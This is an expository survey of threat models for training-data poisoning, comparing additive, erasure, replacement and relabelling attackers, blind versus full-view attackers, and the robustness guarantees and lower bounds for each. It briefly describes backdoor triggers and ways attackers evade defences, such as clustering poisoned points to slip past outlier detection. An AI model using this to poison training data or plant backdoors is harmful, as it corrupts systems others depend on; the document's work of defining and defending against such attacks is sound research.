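# Threat models for data poisoning: what an attacker can change, what it can see, and how guarantees transfer

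## What data poisoning is and what a threat model specifies

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to change how the resulting machine-learning model behaves. The attacker adds, alters or removes training examples without modifying the finished model directly. Ordinary training on the poisoned data then produces the harmful behavior. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts these attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on inputs of every kind, while a targeted attack makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to react to a hidden pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker can later add to any input.

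Attackers can poison training data because developers collect it from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider can put corrupted material on the web and wait for a scraper to collect it, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users. One of the paper's examples is SpamBayes, a filter that scores each email by the words in it. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could fill spam messages with words common in legitimate mail. After training on those messages, the filter gave legitimate mail a higher spam score.

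A threat model specifies exactly what an attacker can do, and how well a defence holds up depends on this. Researchers have proved defences sound under many different threat models, but a proof under one does not automatically hold under another.

### Five bad numbers in a hundred

The basic set-up starts with a sample of n points drawn independently from a distribution, the source of honest data. A learner is any procedure that takes in a dataset and returns an answer, such as an average or a trained neural network. Before training, the attacker changes part of the sample, and the learner receives the result with no indication of which points are still clean.

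Suppose the sample is 100 measurements from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the learner's job is to estimate the mean. The attacker may replace five of the numbers. Say the other 95 average exactly 50. If the attacker sets its five numbers to some value v, the average of all 100 becomes

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × v = 47.5 + 0.05v.

With v = 1,000 the average is 97.5, and with v = 1,000,000 it is 50,047.5. The attacker can produce any average T by setting v = 20T − 950. It doesn't need five numbers to do this. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) shows that one is enough if it is moved far enough from the rest.

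By contrast, the attacker can move the median only a limited distance. When the clean numbers are sorted from smallest to largest, the median is halfway between the 50th and the 51st. To push it up as far as possible, the attacker takes five numbers from the lower half and makes them enormous. Every remaining number above those five drops five places in the order, so the new median is halfway between the old 55th and 56th numbers. In a typical sample that is about 51.3. The result is the same whether the five planted values are a thousand or a trillion, because the median depends on their rank, not their size.

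By replacing more numbers, the attacker can push the median further up the list of clean values. The median stays within the range of those values through 49 replacements, because the two middle numbers are both still clean. At 50, the attacker controls one of the middle numbers and can set the median to any value.

### The four things a threat model fixes

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make, how many it may make, who chooses which points can be changed, and what the attacker knows when it acts. Each of these affects the result for the hundred numbers.

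If deletion is the only kind of change allowed, the attacker has little power over the average here. Removing the five largest numbers lowers it by about 1.1. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains that deleting a point moves the average a long way only if the clean sample already held an extreme value.

The budget limits how much the attacker can change. It is usually written as a corruption rate η, the fraction of the data (or of the distribution's probability) that the attacker may change. Here η is 0.05. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) instead assigns a weight to each change of a point x into a point y and requires that the average weight over the whole sample not exceed 1. If every change has weight 1/η = 20, the total for 100 points may not exceed 100, so the attacker can change five of them. An infinite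 weight forbids a change, so the weights specify both the permitted changes and the budget.

The harm to the median depends on who picks the points. The attacker above chose five numbers from the lower half, where raising them would move the median most. If the five had been picked at random, about half of them would already have been above the middle, and raising those would not have moved the median. It would have moved by about 0.7 on average instead of 1.3. The choice hardly matters for the mean, since an attacker can ruin it by changing any one point.

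A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows when it chooses its corruptions. A full-view attacker sees the entire clean sample first. A blind attacker knows the distribution and the algorithm but must choose its corruptions before the sample is drawn.

Security researchers, including Cinà and colleagues, usually also include the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge of the model and test data in the threat model. Work that aims at proofs can mostly leave out the goal, because it bounds the damage an attacker can do whatever its goal is.

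### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a bound on the learner's error that holds for every attacker the threat model allows. The clean sample is random and can mislead even a good learner, so the bound normally comes with a small failure probability δ. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) state in *Robust Statistics* that, against the full-view attacker, the learner has to succeed on every input the attacker could produce.

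For the median of normal data with standard deviation σ, *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that if η is below 1/3 and δ is not extremely small, then with probability 1 − δ

error ≤ C × (η + √(log(1/δ)/n)) × σ,

where C is a fixed constant. The bound holds even against a full-view attacker who replaces points.

More data shrinks the second term, which is sampling noise, but not the first, which comes from the attacker. For 100 clean measurements with standard deviation 10, the median typically misses the true mean by about 1.25 from noise alone, roughly as much as the attacker adds. With 10,000 measurements, the noise falls to about 0.125, but an attacker with the same corruption rate now controls 500 of them and still moves the median by about 1.26.

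The words "every attacker" are the most important in the definition. Many practical defences are tested against particular attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence can design an attack that evades it. Cinà and colleagues cite one such case, in which Koh and colleagues got past outlier detection by placing several poisoned points close together, so that none looked isolated. A guarantee rules this out in advance, provided that the real attacker stays within the threat model.

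A guarantee also needs an assumption about the clean data. If the distribution could be anything, the learner can't tell whether an extreme value is a corruption or a rare clean point that strongly affects the true mean. Weaker assumptions lead to weaker guarantees. Hopkins and colleagues give error proportional to the corruption rate η for normal data, but only to √η when all that is known is a limit on the variance. Cutting η to a quarter therefore cuts the first bound to a quarter but the second only to a half. The median relies on symmetry to estimate the mean, because the two differ on skewed data even without an attacker.

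### Total variation distance and coupling

Comparing threat models requires a measure of how far an attacker has moved a distribution. The standard one is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and a loaded coin lands heads with probability 0.55, the total variation distance between them is 0.05.

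A coupling is a way of drawing from both distributions together, so that each draw has the right distribution on its own but the two may depend on each other. Separate tosses of the fair and the loaded coin disagree half the time. They disagree less often if one random number between 0 and 1 decides both tosses, with the fair coin landing heads if the number is below 0.50 and the loaded coin landing heads if it is below 0.55. Each coin keeps its correct odds, and the two disagree only when the number is between 0.50 and 0.55, which happens 5% of the time.

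No coupling can do better. The loaded coin comes up heads five percentage points more often than the fair one, so at least 5% of the time it must show heads while the fair coin shows tails. The same match holds for any two distributions P and Q:

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P, Q), is the largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over events S. It also equals the smallest value of Pr[X ≠ Y] over couplings of X from P and Y from Q.

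This equality makes the measure useful for poisoning. A hundred tosses of the loaded coin look exactly like a hundred tosses of the fair coin after someone has turned about five tails into heads. More generally, a blind attacker who replaces points at rate η can produce any distribution within total variation distance η of the clean one.

The distance also implies a limit on the accuracy that any learner can guarantee. Suppose the true distribution is normal with standard deviation 10 and a mean of either 50 or 52.51. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.10. An even mixture of them is at distance 0.05 from each, so an attacker with a budget of η = 0.05 can make the learner's data follow the mixture whichever distribution is true. The data then has the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least 1.26 in one of them.

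That is also the farthest the attacker could move the median of a large sample, so no learner has a smaller worst-case error on this problem than the median, however much data it gets. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves more generally that an attacker who can replace points at rate η can make any two distributions within distance 2η indistinguishable. Since the distance is never more than 1, an attacker can do this to any two distributions once η reaches one half, and no useful guarantee is possible.

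### Origins, and honest data that does not fit

The mathematics of data poisoning began in statistics, in work that did not consider an attacker. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with recognising, in a 1960 paper on contaminated distributions, how badly tiny departures from their assumptions affect some standard methods. Tukey's example compares two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation. On perfectly normal data, the standard deviation needs only about 88 observations to match the precision of the mean absolute deviation with 100. Tukey then mixed in a small share of points from a normal distribution three times as wide. According to Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, a share of 0.18% is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more precise.

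In Huber's contamination model, introduced in 1964, a fixed share of the data comes from an arbitrary other source. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces the model's development through a total variation version in 1965 to strong contamination in 2016, in which the attacker can see all the data and replace some of it.

Computer scientists came to the problem separately. Leslie Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) introduced malicious noise into the theory of learning from labelled examples. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* developed the model, assuming an attacker who has unlimited computing power and can see everything the learner has computed so far. Security research on poisoning began later. Cinà and colleagues date the first attacks to 2006, in three computer security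 papers that used rules of thumb for particular applications. A general formulation of poisoning as an optimisation problem followed in 2012, and targeted and backdoor attacks in 2017.

Datasets still contain accidental errors, which were statisticians' original concern. Hampel lists misplaced decimal points, copying errors and measurements of the wrong population, and judges that 5–10% wrong values in a dataset are "the rule rather than the exception". A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% wrong values. Even careful measurements follow the normal curve only approximately.

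Coupling lets us treat model misspecification as poisoning. Suppose a statistician assumes normal data, and the true distribution is at total variation distance 0.05 from a normal one. Then each real observation can be paired with a normal draw that equals it 95% of the time, so the real sample is a normal sample with about 5% of its points replaced. A guarantee against a full-view replacement attacker therefore also covers this misspecification, provided it tolerates somewhat more than 5% corruption. It needs that margin because the number of mismatched points varies from sample to sample. In a sample of 100, it exceeds five about 38% of the time and ten about 1% of the time. Hopkins and colleagues therefore allow for corruption at twice the rate, 2η, in their proof, and the chance of exceeding 2η shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

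## What the attacker may change: adding, erasing, replacing and relabelling

The attacker in the example of the hundred measurements replaces points. Other attackers can only add points, only remove them, or only change labels. Each kind of change has two definitions, one for a full-view attacker who edits a sample and one for a blind attacker who edits the distribution it is drawn from.

An additive attacker inserts points and leaves the clean ones alone. If the learner is to receive n points, (1 − η)n of them come from the clean distribution D, the attacker adds ηn of its own, and a random shuffle hides which are which. In the blind version, Huber's contamination model, the attacker picks any distribution E and the learner receives independent draws from the mixture

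(1 − η)D + ηE.

An erasure-only attacker removes up to ηn of n clean points, and the learner gets the rest. A blind erasure-only attacker picks an event with probability 1 − η under D, and the learner receives draws from D conditioned on that event. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) describes this as selective censoring. For each value x, the attacker keeps x with probability a(x). If a(x) averages 1 − η over D, the remaining points follow the distribution a(x)D(x)/(1 − η).

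A replacement attacker can swap up to ηn points for any others. A blind replacement attacker can produce any distribution within total variation distance η of D.

When each example is an input with a label, such as an email marked "spam" or "not spam", a relabelling attacker may change up to ηn labels but no inputs. If a rule f gives the clean labels, the blind version of this attacker can replace f with any rule g that disagrees with it on inputs of total probability at most η. Learning theorists call this agnostic noise.

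### A fair coin at η = 0.1

Suppose D is a fair coin and the attacker wants to change how often heads appears in the data. If the attacker adds tosses that make up 10% of the resulting data, the probability of heads becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × h, where h is the probability of heads among the added tosses. Since h can be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

The erasure attacker can keep every head and drop each tail with probability 0.2. This removes a tenth of all tosses and raises the probability of heads to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Dropping heads instead lowers it to about 0.444. The replacement attacker can turn tails into heads or heads into tails, which lets it set the probability of heads anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It can shift the probability twice as far as the additive attacker because each replacement removes one outcome as well as adding the other.

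Erasing seems slightly stronger than adding here because of how η is defined. Ten planted tosses are a tenth of the hundred the learner sees, while ten erased tosses are equal to a ninth of the ninety that remain. Vallinayagam and colleagues count erasures as a fraction of the tosses that remain, so their rate of 0.1 means removing one toss in eleven. This gives an erasure range of 0.45 to 0.55, the same as for adding.

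Relabelling requires examples that have an input as well as a label. Suppose half the tosses come from a penny and half from a dime, and the learner has to predict the result of a toss from which coin was used. An attacker who can relabel 10% of the data, and relabels only penny tosses, can move the penny's probability of heads from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but pennies still make up half the data. An attacker who can replace 10% of the data could also change the penny's share to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

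### Creating values and removing them

Heads and tails are both common, which hides an important difference between adding and erasing. Suppose a thick coin lands on its edge in 2% of tosses. An additive attacker can dilute these tosses but not remove them, so their share can't fall below 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%. An erasure attacker can remove all of them using a fifth of its budget. If a thinner coin never lands on its edge, an additive attacker can still make edge landings a tenth of the data, but an erasure attacker can't produce any.

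In general, a blind attacker can turn D into D′ by adding exactly when

D′(x) ≥ (1 − η)D(x) for every value x,

and by erasing exactly when

D′(x) ≤ D(x)/(1 − η) for every value x.

For adding, the inequality follows directly from the mixture formula. Conversely, if the inequality holds, then E = (D′ − (1 − η)D)/η is never negative and sums to 1, so it is a distribution the attacker could have planted. For erasing, the attacker can set a(x) = (1 − η)D′(x)/D(x), which is at most 1 by the inequality.

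A replacement attacker can both remove a rare value and invent a new one, as long as the probability it moves totals no more than η. Backdoor attacks rely on a trigger that clean examples may never contain, and only an attacker who can add or replace examples can plant such a trigger. Erasure is dangerous because it can remove the rare values a learner depends on. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) proved that a learnable class of distributions always stays learnable when an attacker adds points, but not always when the attacker erases points.

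### One definition for all four

The weights that Blanc and Valiant assign to changes can express all four kinds of attacker. Their cost function ρ(x, y) gives the weight of changing x into y, and leaving a point alone is free. A full-view attacker may turn the sample S into S′ if

(1/n) × Σ ρ(Sᵢ, S′ᵢ) ≤ 1.

A blind attacker may turn D into D′ if x from D and x′ from D′ can be coupled so that the expected cost E[ρ(x, x′)] is at most 1.

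| Kind of change | What the attacker may do, and the cost | What has infinite cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Change any point into any other, for 1/η | Nothing |
| Relabelling | Change a label, for 1/η | Changing an input |
| Erasing | Turn a point into ∅, for 1/η | Any other change |
| Adding | Turn ∅ into any point, for free | Changing a real point |

In the replacement row, the expected cost is Pr[x ≠ x′]/η. A coupling of D and D′ with expected cost at most 1 exists exactly when their total variation distance is at most η, so this cost function defines the same blind attacker as before.

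The symbol ∅ stands for an empty slot. The definition pairs each point with what it becomes, so the sample can't change length, and erasing a point leaves an empty slot. Additions are limited by the number of slots that start empty. Each slot does so with probability η, and the attacker can fill every empty one. The number of points it can plant is therefore random. With 100 slots and η = 0.1, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. With 10,000 slots, they are 1,000 and 30. Blanc and Valiant show that this variation makes no essential difference.

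The framework also covers attackers that have no standard name, because the cost can depend on which point the attacker changes. Suppose altering a scraped web page costs 10, altering a record from a paid supplier costs 50, and altering an in-house record has infinite cost. In a dataset of 100 examples, the attacker has a total budget of 100, which is enough to change ten web pages, two supplier records, or five web pages and one supplier record.

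Blanc and Valiant define the degree of a cost function as the largest number of values that any one point can take at finite cost. The degree is 2 for erasing, since a point is either kept or erased, and 2 for relabelling when there are two labels. For replacing, it is the number of possible data points, which can be very large. The amount of extra data their method needs to withstand a full-view attacker depends on the degree only through its logarithm.

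### Telling two distributions apart

In hypothesis testing, the learner knows two distributions, p and q, and must decide which one produced the data. Vallinayagam and colleagues asked how many samples this takes when a blind attacker corrupts the true distribution. They required the worst-case probabilities of mistaking p for q and q for p to add up to at most 1/10.

On clean data, the best test multiplies the likelihood ratios p(x)/q(x) of all the points, but a single planted point with an extreme ratio can overturn the result. In 1965, Huber showed that for additive and replacement attackers the best test caps each ratio from above and below, at levels that depend on p, q and η. This capped test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for the two corrupted distributions that are hardest to tell apart. Vallinayagam and colleagues worked out the corresponding pair of distributions for erasure.

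Their main example has three symbols:

| Symbol | Probability under p | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 − 10η | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 + 8η | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2η | 0 |

Symbol 3 never occurs under q, so seeing it once in clean data proves that the source is p. If η = 0.0001, symbol 3 has probability 0.0002 under p, and about 11,500 clean draws from p give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

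An erasure attacker can cut the frequency of symbol 3 to about one in 10,000, but it can't make the symbol appear under q. Seeing symbol 3 therefore still rules out q, though the learner needs about 23,000 draws to be reasonably sure of seeing it.

An additive attacker can barely reduce the frequency of symbol 3 under p, but it can insert fake copies of the symbol under q at a rate of one in 10,000 draws. The learner then has to count how often symbol 3 appears and distinguish a rate of two in 10,000 under p from one in 10,000 under q. About 160,000 draws are enough to do this.

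A replacement attacker can lower the rate of symbol 3 under p and raise it under q until both are one in 10,000, so that symbol 3 gives the learner no information. The learner must then rely on a difference of eight in 10,000 in the frequencies of symbols 1 and 2, which takes about 4.2 million draws to detect.

As η shrinks in this example, the number of samples grows like 1/η under adding or erasing and like 1/η² under replacing. When η is at most a quarter of the total variation distance TV(p, q), the number of samples always lies, up to constant factors, between 1/TV(p, q) and 1/TV(p, q)², so no example in that range has a gap of a higher order.

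The weaker attackers can match the replacement attacker if their rates are roughly doubled. At a rate of about 2η, an additive attacker can add symbol 3 to samples from q as often as it occurs under p, and an erasure attacker can remove it entirely from samples from p. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that for every p and q, up to constant factors, withstanding replacement at rate η takes no more samples than withstanding addition at rate 2η, or erasure at a rate slightly above 2η. Likewise, withstanding addition at rate η takes no more samples than withstanding erasure at a rate slightly above η. In general, the factor of 2 can't be smaller.

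The number of samples needed can be very sensitive to η. Halving the replacement attacker's budget in the example cuts the requirement from 4.2 million draws to about 100,000. The paper also shows that even a change that is a vanishing fraction of η can alter the sample size by a polynomial factor. Underestimating η is worse, because if a test's caps are set for a rate slightly below the true one, its two error probabilities can add up to nearly 1 however much data it gets, which is about as bad as guessing.

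### Estimating a Gaussian mean efficiently

For a single normal measurement with standard deviation σ, replacing data can cause about twice as much error as adding it. In the earlier example, with σ = 10 and η = 0.05, a replacement attacker could move the median of a large sample by 1.26. An additive attacker can move it by only 0.66, for the same reason that it moved the coin half as far. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) proves that the median is again the best possible estimator. For small η, the best possible worst-case error is about 1.25ησ under adding and 2.51ησ under replacing.

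Now suppose each data point has d independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the error is the distance between the estimated and true mean vectors. With unlimited computing time, the error is still proportional to η under both attackers, whatever the dimension. The Tukey median, a point that lies close to the median in every direction, achieves this error with a number of samples proportional to d/η². But nobody knows a fast way to compute it in general, because the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d.

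The same team's 2016 algorithm is fast. It looks for a direction in which the data varies more than it should and discards extreme points along it. Its error against a replacement attacker is proportional to η√log(1/η). The extra factor, √log(1/η), appears because some clean points are extreme too. In any one direction, roughly a fraction η of clean points lie at least √(2 log(1/η)) standard deviations from the mean. An attacker can hide its points at about that distance and shift the average by η times that distance. The extra factor is modest in practice, about 2.1 at η = 0.01 and 3.7 at η = 0.000001.

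The 2017 paper removes this factor for attackers who can only add points. (It calls its model "strong contamination", a term that usually refers to replacement.) The new algorithm examines about log(1/η) perpendicular directions together. A clean point is sometimes far from the mean in one direction but very rarely in many at once, so the algorithm can discard planted points that the older one had to keep. It exhaustively searches the few suspicious directions that may remain, which takes time exponential in log(1/η) and therefore only polynomial in 1/η. Its error is within a factor of √2 of the best any algorithm could guarantee. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) later achieved error proportional to η in nearly linear time, with close to d/η² samples.

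Replacement appears to be harder. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, studied statistical query algorithms. These algorithms ask for the average of a chosen function over the data distribution and receive an approximate answer, without ever seeing individual points. Many standard methods work this way, including the 2016 algorithm. The paper proves that a statistical query algorithm facing a replacement attacker needs more than polynomial effort to improve on η√log(1/η) by any fixed power of log(1/η).

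An attacker who can both remove and add points can use each change to hide the effect of the other. Suppose the true mean in some direction is 0.03, and an attacker with η = 0.01 wants it to look like zero. An additive attacker can place its 1% of points at −2.97. This brings the average to zero but raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 1.08, and an algorithm given the clean variance can test for this excess. A replacement attacker can put the same points in place of the most extreme 1% of the clean ones, so the variance is only about 1.005.

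The corrupted distribution in the proof matches a standard Gaussian in its mean, its variance and the averages of higher powers, up to a power of order log(1/η)^(1/4). The shift lies along one secret direction, and the data is exactly Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. High-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so an algorithm that tries them one by one is unlikely to find the right one.

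This gap comes from the kind of change the attacker makes, not from what it sees. The lower bound holds even for a blind replacement attacker, while the 2017 algorithm withstands an additive attacker who has seen every clean point. The lower bound needs no unproved assumption about computational hardness, but it covers only statistical query algorithms, so a different kind of fast algorithm could still do better. The 2016 lower-bound paper also gives a slower algorithm that does better, with error proportional to η against replacement and a running time that grows like d raised to a power of order √log(1/η).

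The advantage of facing only additions also depends on the data being Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues show this with distributions that are missing a tail. Cutting off the top 1% of a standard normal distribution lowers its mean to about −0.027, and cutting off the bottom 1% raises it to about +0.027. In either case, an additive attacker with η = 0.01 can put the missing tail back, so that the learner sees a standard normal. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so its error is at least 0.027 in one of them. For data known to be Gaussian, the corresponding limit is about 0.0125. As η shrinks, the limit for these truncated distributions is of order η√log(1/η), so even unlimited computing time can't remove the √log(1/η) factor.

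Under ordinary addition, the error never falls below a fixed multiple of η, however much data the learner collects. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) describes two models with tighter limits on the attacker, in which the error does shrink to zero as the data grows. In the mean-shift model, each planted point must carry the same Gaussian noise as a clean one, and the attacker chooses only its centre. For a fixed corruption rate, reaching error r takes roughly d/r² samples plus a number that grows exponentially in 1/r².

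The other model, realizable contamination, concerns missing data. A share η of the records is chosen at random, and the attacker, who knows their values, decides which of them to hide from the learner. No value can lose more than a share η of its occurrences, so the attacker can change the relative frequency of two values by a factor of at most 1/(1 − η). Shifting a Gaussian mean changes relative frequencies by ever larger factors further out in the tails, so with enough data the learner can identify the true mean from the tails. Such extreme points are rare, so high accuracy requires many samples. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) shows that the computation or data needed by statistical query algorithms also rises steeply with the dimension d. To reach an error r well below η, they need either exponentially many queries or answers so precise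 that the number of samples is about d raised to a power of order (η/r)², up to logarithmic factors.

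## What the attacker knows and which points it may touch

A full-view attacker and a blind attacker can have the same budget and make the same kinds of change. They differ in whether they commit to their corruptions after the clean sample exists or before. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, define both attackers through a game, as cryptographers do. In one of their examples, an algorithm searches patient records for the few features that affect how severe a disease is. The game for the blind attacker has four steps:

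1. The attacker, who knows the data distribution, the algorithm and its own budget of k records, hands over k poisoned records.
2. A referee draws n clean records from the distribution.
3. The referee runs the algorithm on the clean records alone, and then on the clean and poisoned records together.
4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

The full-view game swaps the first two steps, and the referee shows the clean records to the attacker before the attacker chooses the poisoned ones. Both games limit the size of the values in a poisoned record.

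The blind attacker can still draw as many practice samples as it likes, run the algorithm on each, and choose the poison that does the most damage on average. It lacks only the result of the random draw that the learner will use. Deng and colleagues compare this hidden draw to the secret randomness in cryptography, where a cipher protects a message even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is random and secret. They distinguish this from "security through obscurity", in which a defence relies on hiding its own design.

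Such an attacker can arise when several organisations train a model together through a protocol that hides each one's records from the others. A dishonest participant can learn the distribution from its own records without seeing anyone else's.

Deng and colleagues also sort published attacks by the access they need. Feature-collision attacks plant points close to one target input so that the model misclassifies it, and they usually don't require the training set. Attacks that optimise the poison against the trained model rely heavily on the training set. Label flipping is possible with or without it, since an attacker can flip labels at random or use the training set to find the labels that matter most.

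### The order of the quantifiers

Suppose a tester looks at two rolls of a die and calls the die loaded if they match. The die is fair, but the attacker makes up one of the rolls, so η is 1/2.

A blind attacker must choose its number before the real roll. Whichever number it chooses, the real roll matches it with probability 1/6, the same as for two honest rolls, so the attack achieves nothing. A full-view attacker waits for the real roll and copies it, so the tester is wrong every time.

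Two similar sentences describe what the tester would need to guarantee:

- **Blind attacker:** for every number the attacker may plant, the tester is right with probability 5/6 over the real roll.
- **Full-view attacker:** with probability 5/6 over the real roll, the tester is right for every number the attacker may plant.

The first sentence is true. The second is false, because for every real roll there is a number that fools the tester.

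Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe the general difference in the same way, as a swap of "for all" and "with high probability". If D is the clean distribution and δ the permitted failure probability, a guarantee against the blind attacker is

for every allowed D′: Pr[the learner succeeds on S′] ≥ 1 − δ, where S′ is a sample from D′.

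A guarantee against the full-view attacker is

Pr[the learner succeeds on every allowed S′] ≥ 1 − δ, where S is a sample from D and S′ is a corruption of S.

The two kinds of guarantee can be compared on a grid with a row for each clean sample, a column for each corruption, and a cross wherever the learner fails. For the die, the grid has six rows and six columns, with crosses along the diagonal. A guarantee against the blind attacker limits the share of cells in each column that have a cross, which here is one in six. A guarantee against the full-view attacker limits the share of rows that contain any cross, which here is all of them.

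The gap can persist in large samples. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that counts the heads in a series of fair coin tosses and outputs "yes" if the count is divisible by 100. With 10,000 tosses, it outputs "yes" about 1% of the time. If η is 0.01, a blind attacker can move the probability of heads anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51, but that rate stays about the same. A full-view attacker may change 100 tosses, and the count is never more than 50 away from a multiple of 100, so this attacker can force a "yes" on practically every sample. The algorithm has no practical use, but the example rules out any theorem that extends guarantees from the blind attacker to the full-view one for every algorithm without modification.

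### Attackers who know part of the sample

When data arrives as a stream, an attacker may have to decide what to do with each example knowing the earlier ones but not the later ones. Deng and colleagues place these online attackers between the blind and the full-view attacker. In the die test, suppose a coin toss decides whether the planted roll comes first or second. If it comes second, the attacker copies the real roll. If it comes first, the attacker has to guess. The tester is then wrong with probability

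1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12,

or about 58%, compared with 17% for the blind attacker and 100% for the full-view one.

Other attackers see a random share of the data, for instance because they have broken into one of several databases. Deng and colleagues tested shares from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Their attacker finds the most vulnerable feature in the records it can see and assumes that the same feature is vulnerable in the full dataset. The attack gradually improves as the share grows.

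An attacker who sees none of the clean sample can still have more freedom than Huber's model allows. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who prepares a fixed batch of ηn points before the clean sample is drawn. These points can't depend on the clean sample, but they can depend on each other. In Huber's model, every planted point is an independent draw from one distribution. For example, a fixed batch of ten coin tosses can be chosen to have exactly five heads every time, while ten independent tosses of a fair coin have exactly five heads only about 25% of the time.

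The size of a fixed batch is also certain. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that Huber's model, by contrast, sets only the average number of planted points and no upper limit. Canonne and colleagues conjecture that detecting a shift in a Gaussian mean takes more data against a fixed batch than against Huber's attacker.

### Choosing by position or by value

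A blind attacker that removes or replaces clean points has to specify them in advance. It can either list positions, such as the 7th and 12th examples, or give a rule about values, such as "every toss that lands on its edge".

The blind erasure attacker defined earlier deletes tosses by rule, so it can remove every toss where a thick coin lands on its edge. An attacker who can only list positions deletes tosses without regard to how they landed, so on average edge landings make up the same share of the remaining tosses as before.

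In Deng and colleagues' version of blind deletion, the attacker chooses which positions to delete without seeing the data, so it can only leave the learner with a smaller honest sample. A proof that this kind of deletion is harmless therefore doesn't cover selective censoring, where the attacker chooses which points to delete based on what they contain.

Canonne and colleagues' attacker also lists the positions it will overwrite. They note that this attacker is equivalent to one who only adds points, because the clean points it overwrites are a random selection. They credit Guy Blanc with pointing out the alternative, in which a blind attacker removes part of the distribution according to a rule.

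### Whether chance or the attacker picks the points

What an attacker knows is separate from which points it may corrupt. An attacker might read the whole dataset but be able to change only the records that happen to pass through a server it controls. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out learning theory's standard model for each case, for learning from labelled examples.

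Under **malicious noise**, examples arrive one at a time. Each is a clean draw with a correct label, but with probability η, independently of everything else, the attacker may replace it with any input and any label. The attacker knows the earlier examples but not the later ones.

In the **nasty noise** model, the attacker sees all n clean examples and chooses which ones to replace, using any input and any label. The number it replaces must follow a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability η.

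Suppose a spam filter's training set has 100 emails, four of which are the only examples of a new kind of fraud, and η is 0.1. Under malicious noise, the attacker can replace all four with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and can replace none of them about 66% of the time. Under nasty noise, it can replace all four whenever its quota is at least four, which happens about 99% of the time.

Nasty noise differs from malicious noise in two ways, because the nasty attacker both sees the whole dataset and chooses which points to corrupt. To separate these two powers, Blanc, Huang and colleagues use an intermediate model that they call strong malicious noise. Chance still picks the points, but the attacker sees the complete clean dataset, and which examples it may corrupt, before it changes anything. In the spam example, this extra knowledge can only help the attacker decide what to write in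 the points chance picks, not reach the four emails.

The clean examples lost to malicious noise are a random selection, as they are with a list of positions. Blanc, Huang and colleagues therefore treat both versions of malicious noise as additive, whereas a nasty attacker can choose which clean examples to remove before adding its own. They show that this difference can be very large for fast learning algorithms when the input distribution is fixed.

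An attacker's knowledge can also differ between choosing which points to change and choosing their new values. In *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models*, Mukhoty, Dey and Kar (2022) study a "partially adaptive" attacker who chooses which labels to change without seeing the data, but chooses the new labels with full knowledge of it. When the examples are independent draws, the first choice is effectively random, so this attacker resembles strong malicious noise limited to labels.

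The quota in nasty noise gives the attacker another small advantage. With 100 examples and η = 0.1, the quota averages ten, but the attacker may match the large quotas to the samples where extra changes do the most harm. Strong contamination, the corresponding model in statistics, allows up to ηn changes. Blanc and Valiant treat the two names as synonyms.

### The models side by side

Every attacker in this table knows the clean distribution and the algorithm. The third column lists what it knows about the particular sample.

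| Model | Kind of change | Knowledge of the sample | Who picks the points | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's contamination | Adding | None | Chance | Blind additive noise |
| Fixed batch | Adding, in effect | None | Attacker, by position | Oblivious or weak contamination |
| Malicious noise | Adding, in effect | Earlier examples | Chance | |
| Strong malicious noise | Adding, in effect | All of it | Chance | |
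| Full-view addition | Adding | All of it | No one, as all clean points stay | Adaptive Huber contamination |
| Blind erasure | Erasing | None | Attacker, by rule | Oblivious subtractive contamination |
| Full-view erasure | Erasing | All of it | Attacker | Adaptive subtractive contamination |
| Agnostic noise | Relabelling | None | Attacker, by rule | |
| Nasty classification noise | Relabelling | All of it | Attacker | |
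| Total variation contamination | Replacing | None | Attacker, by rule | TV noise; general, non-adaptive contamination |
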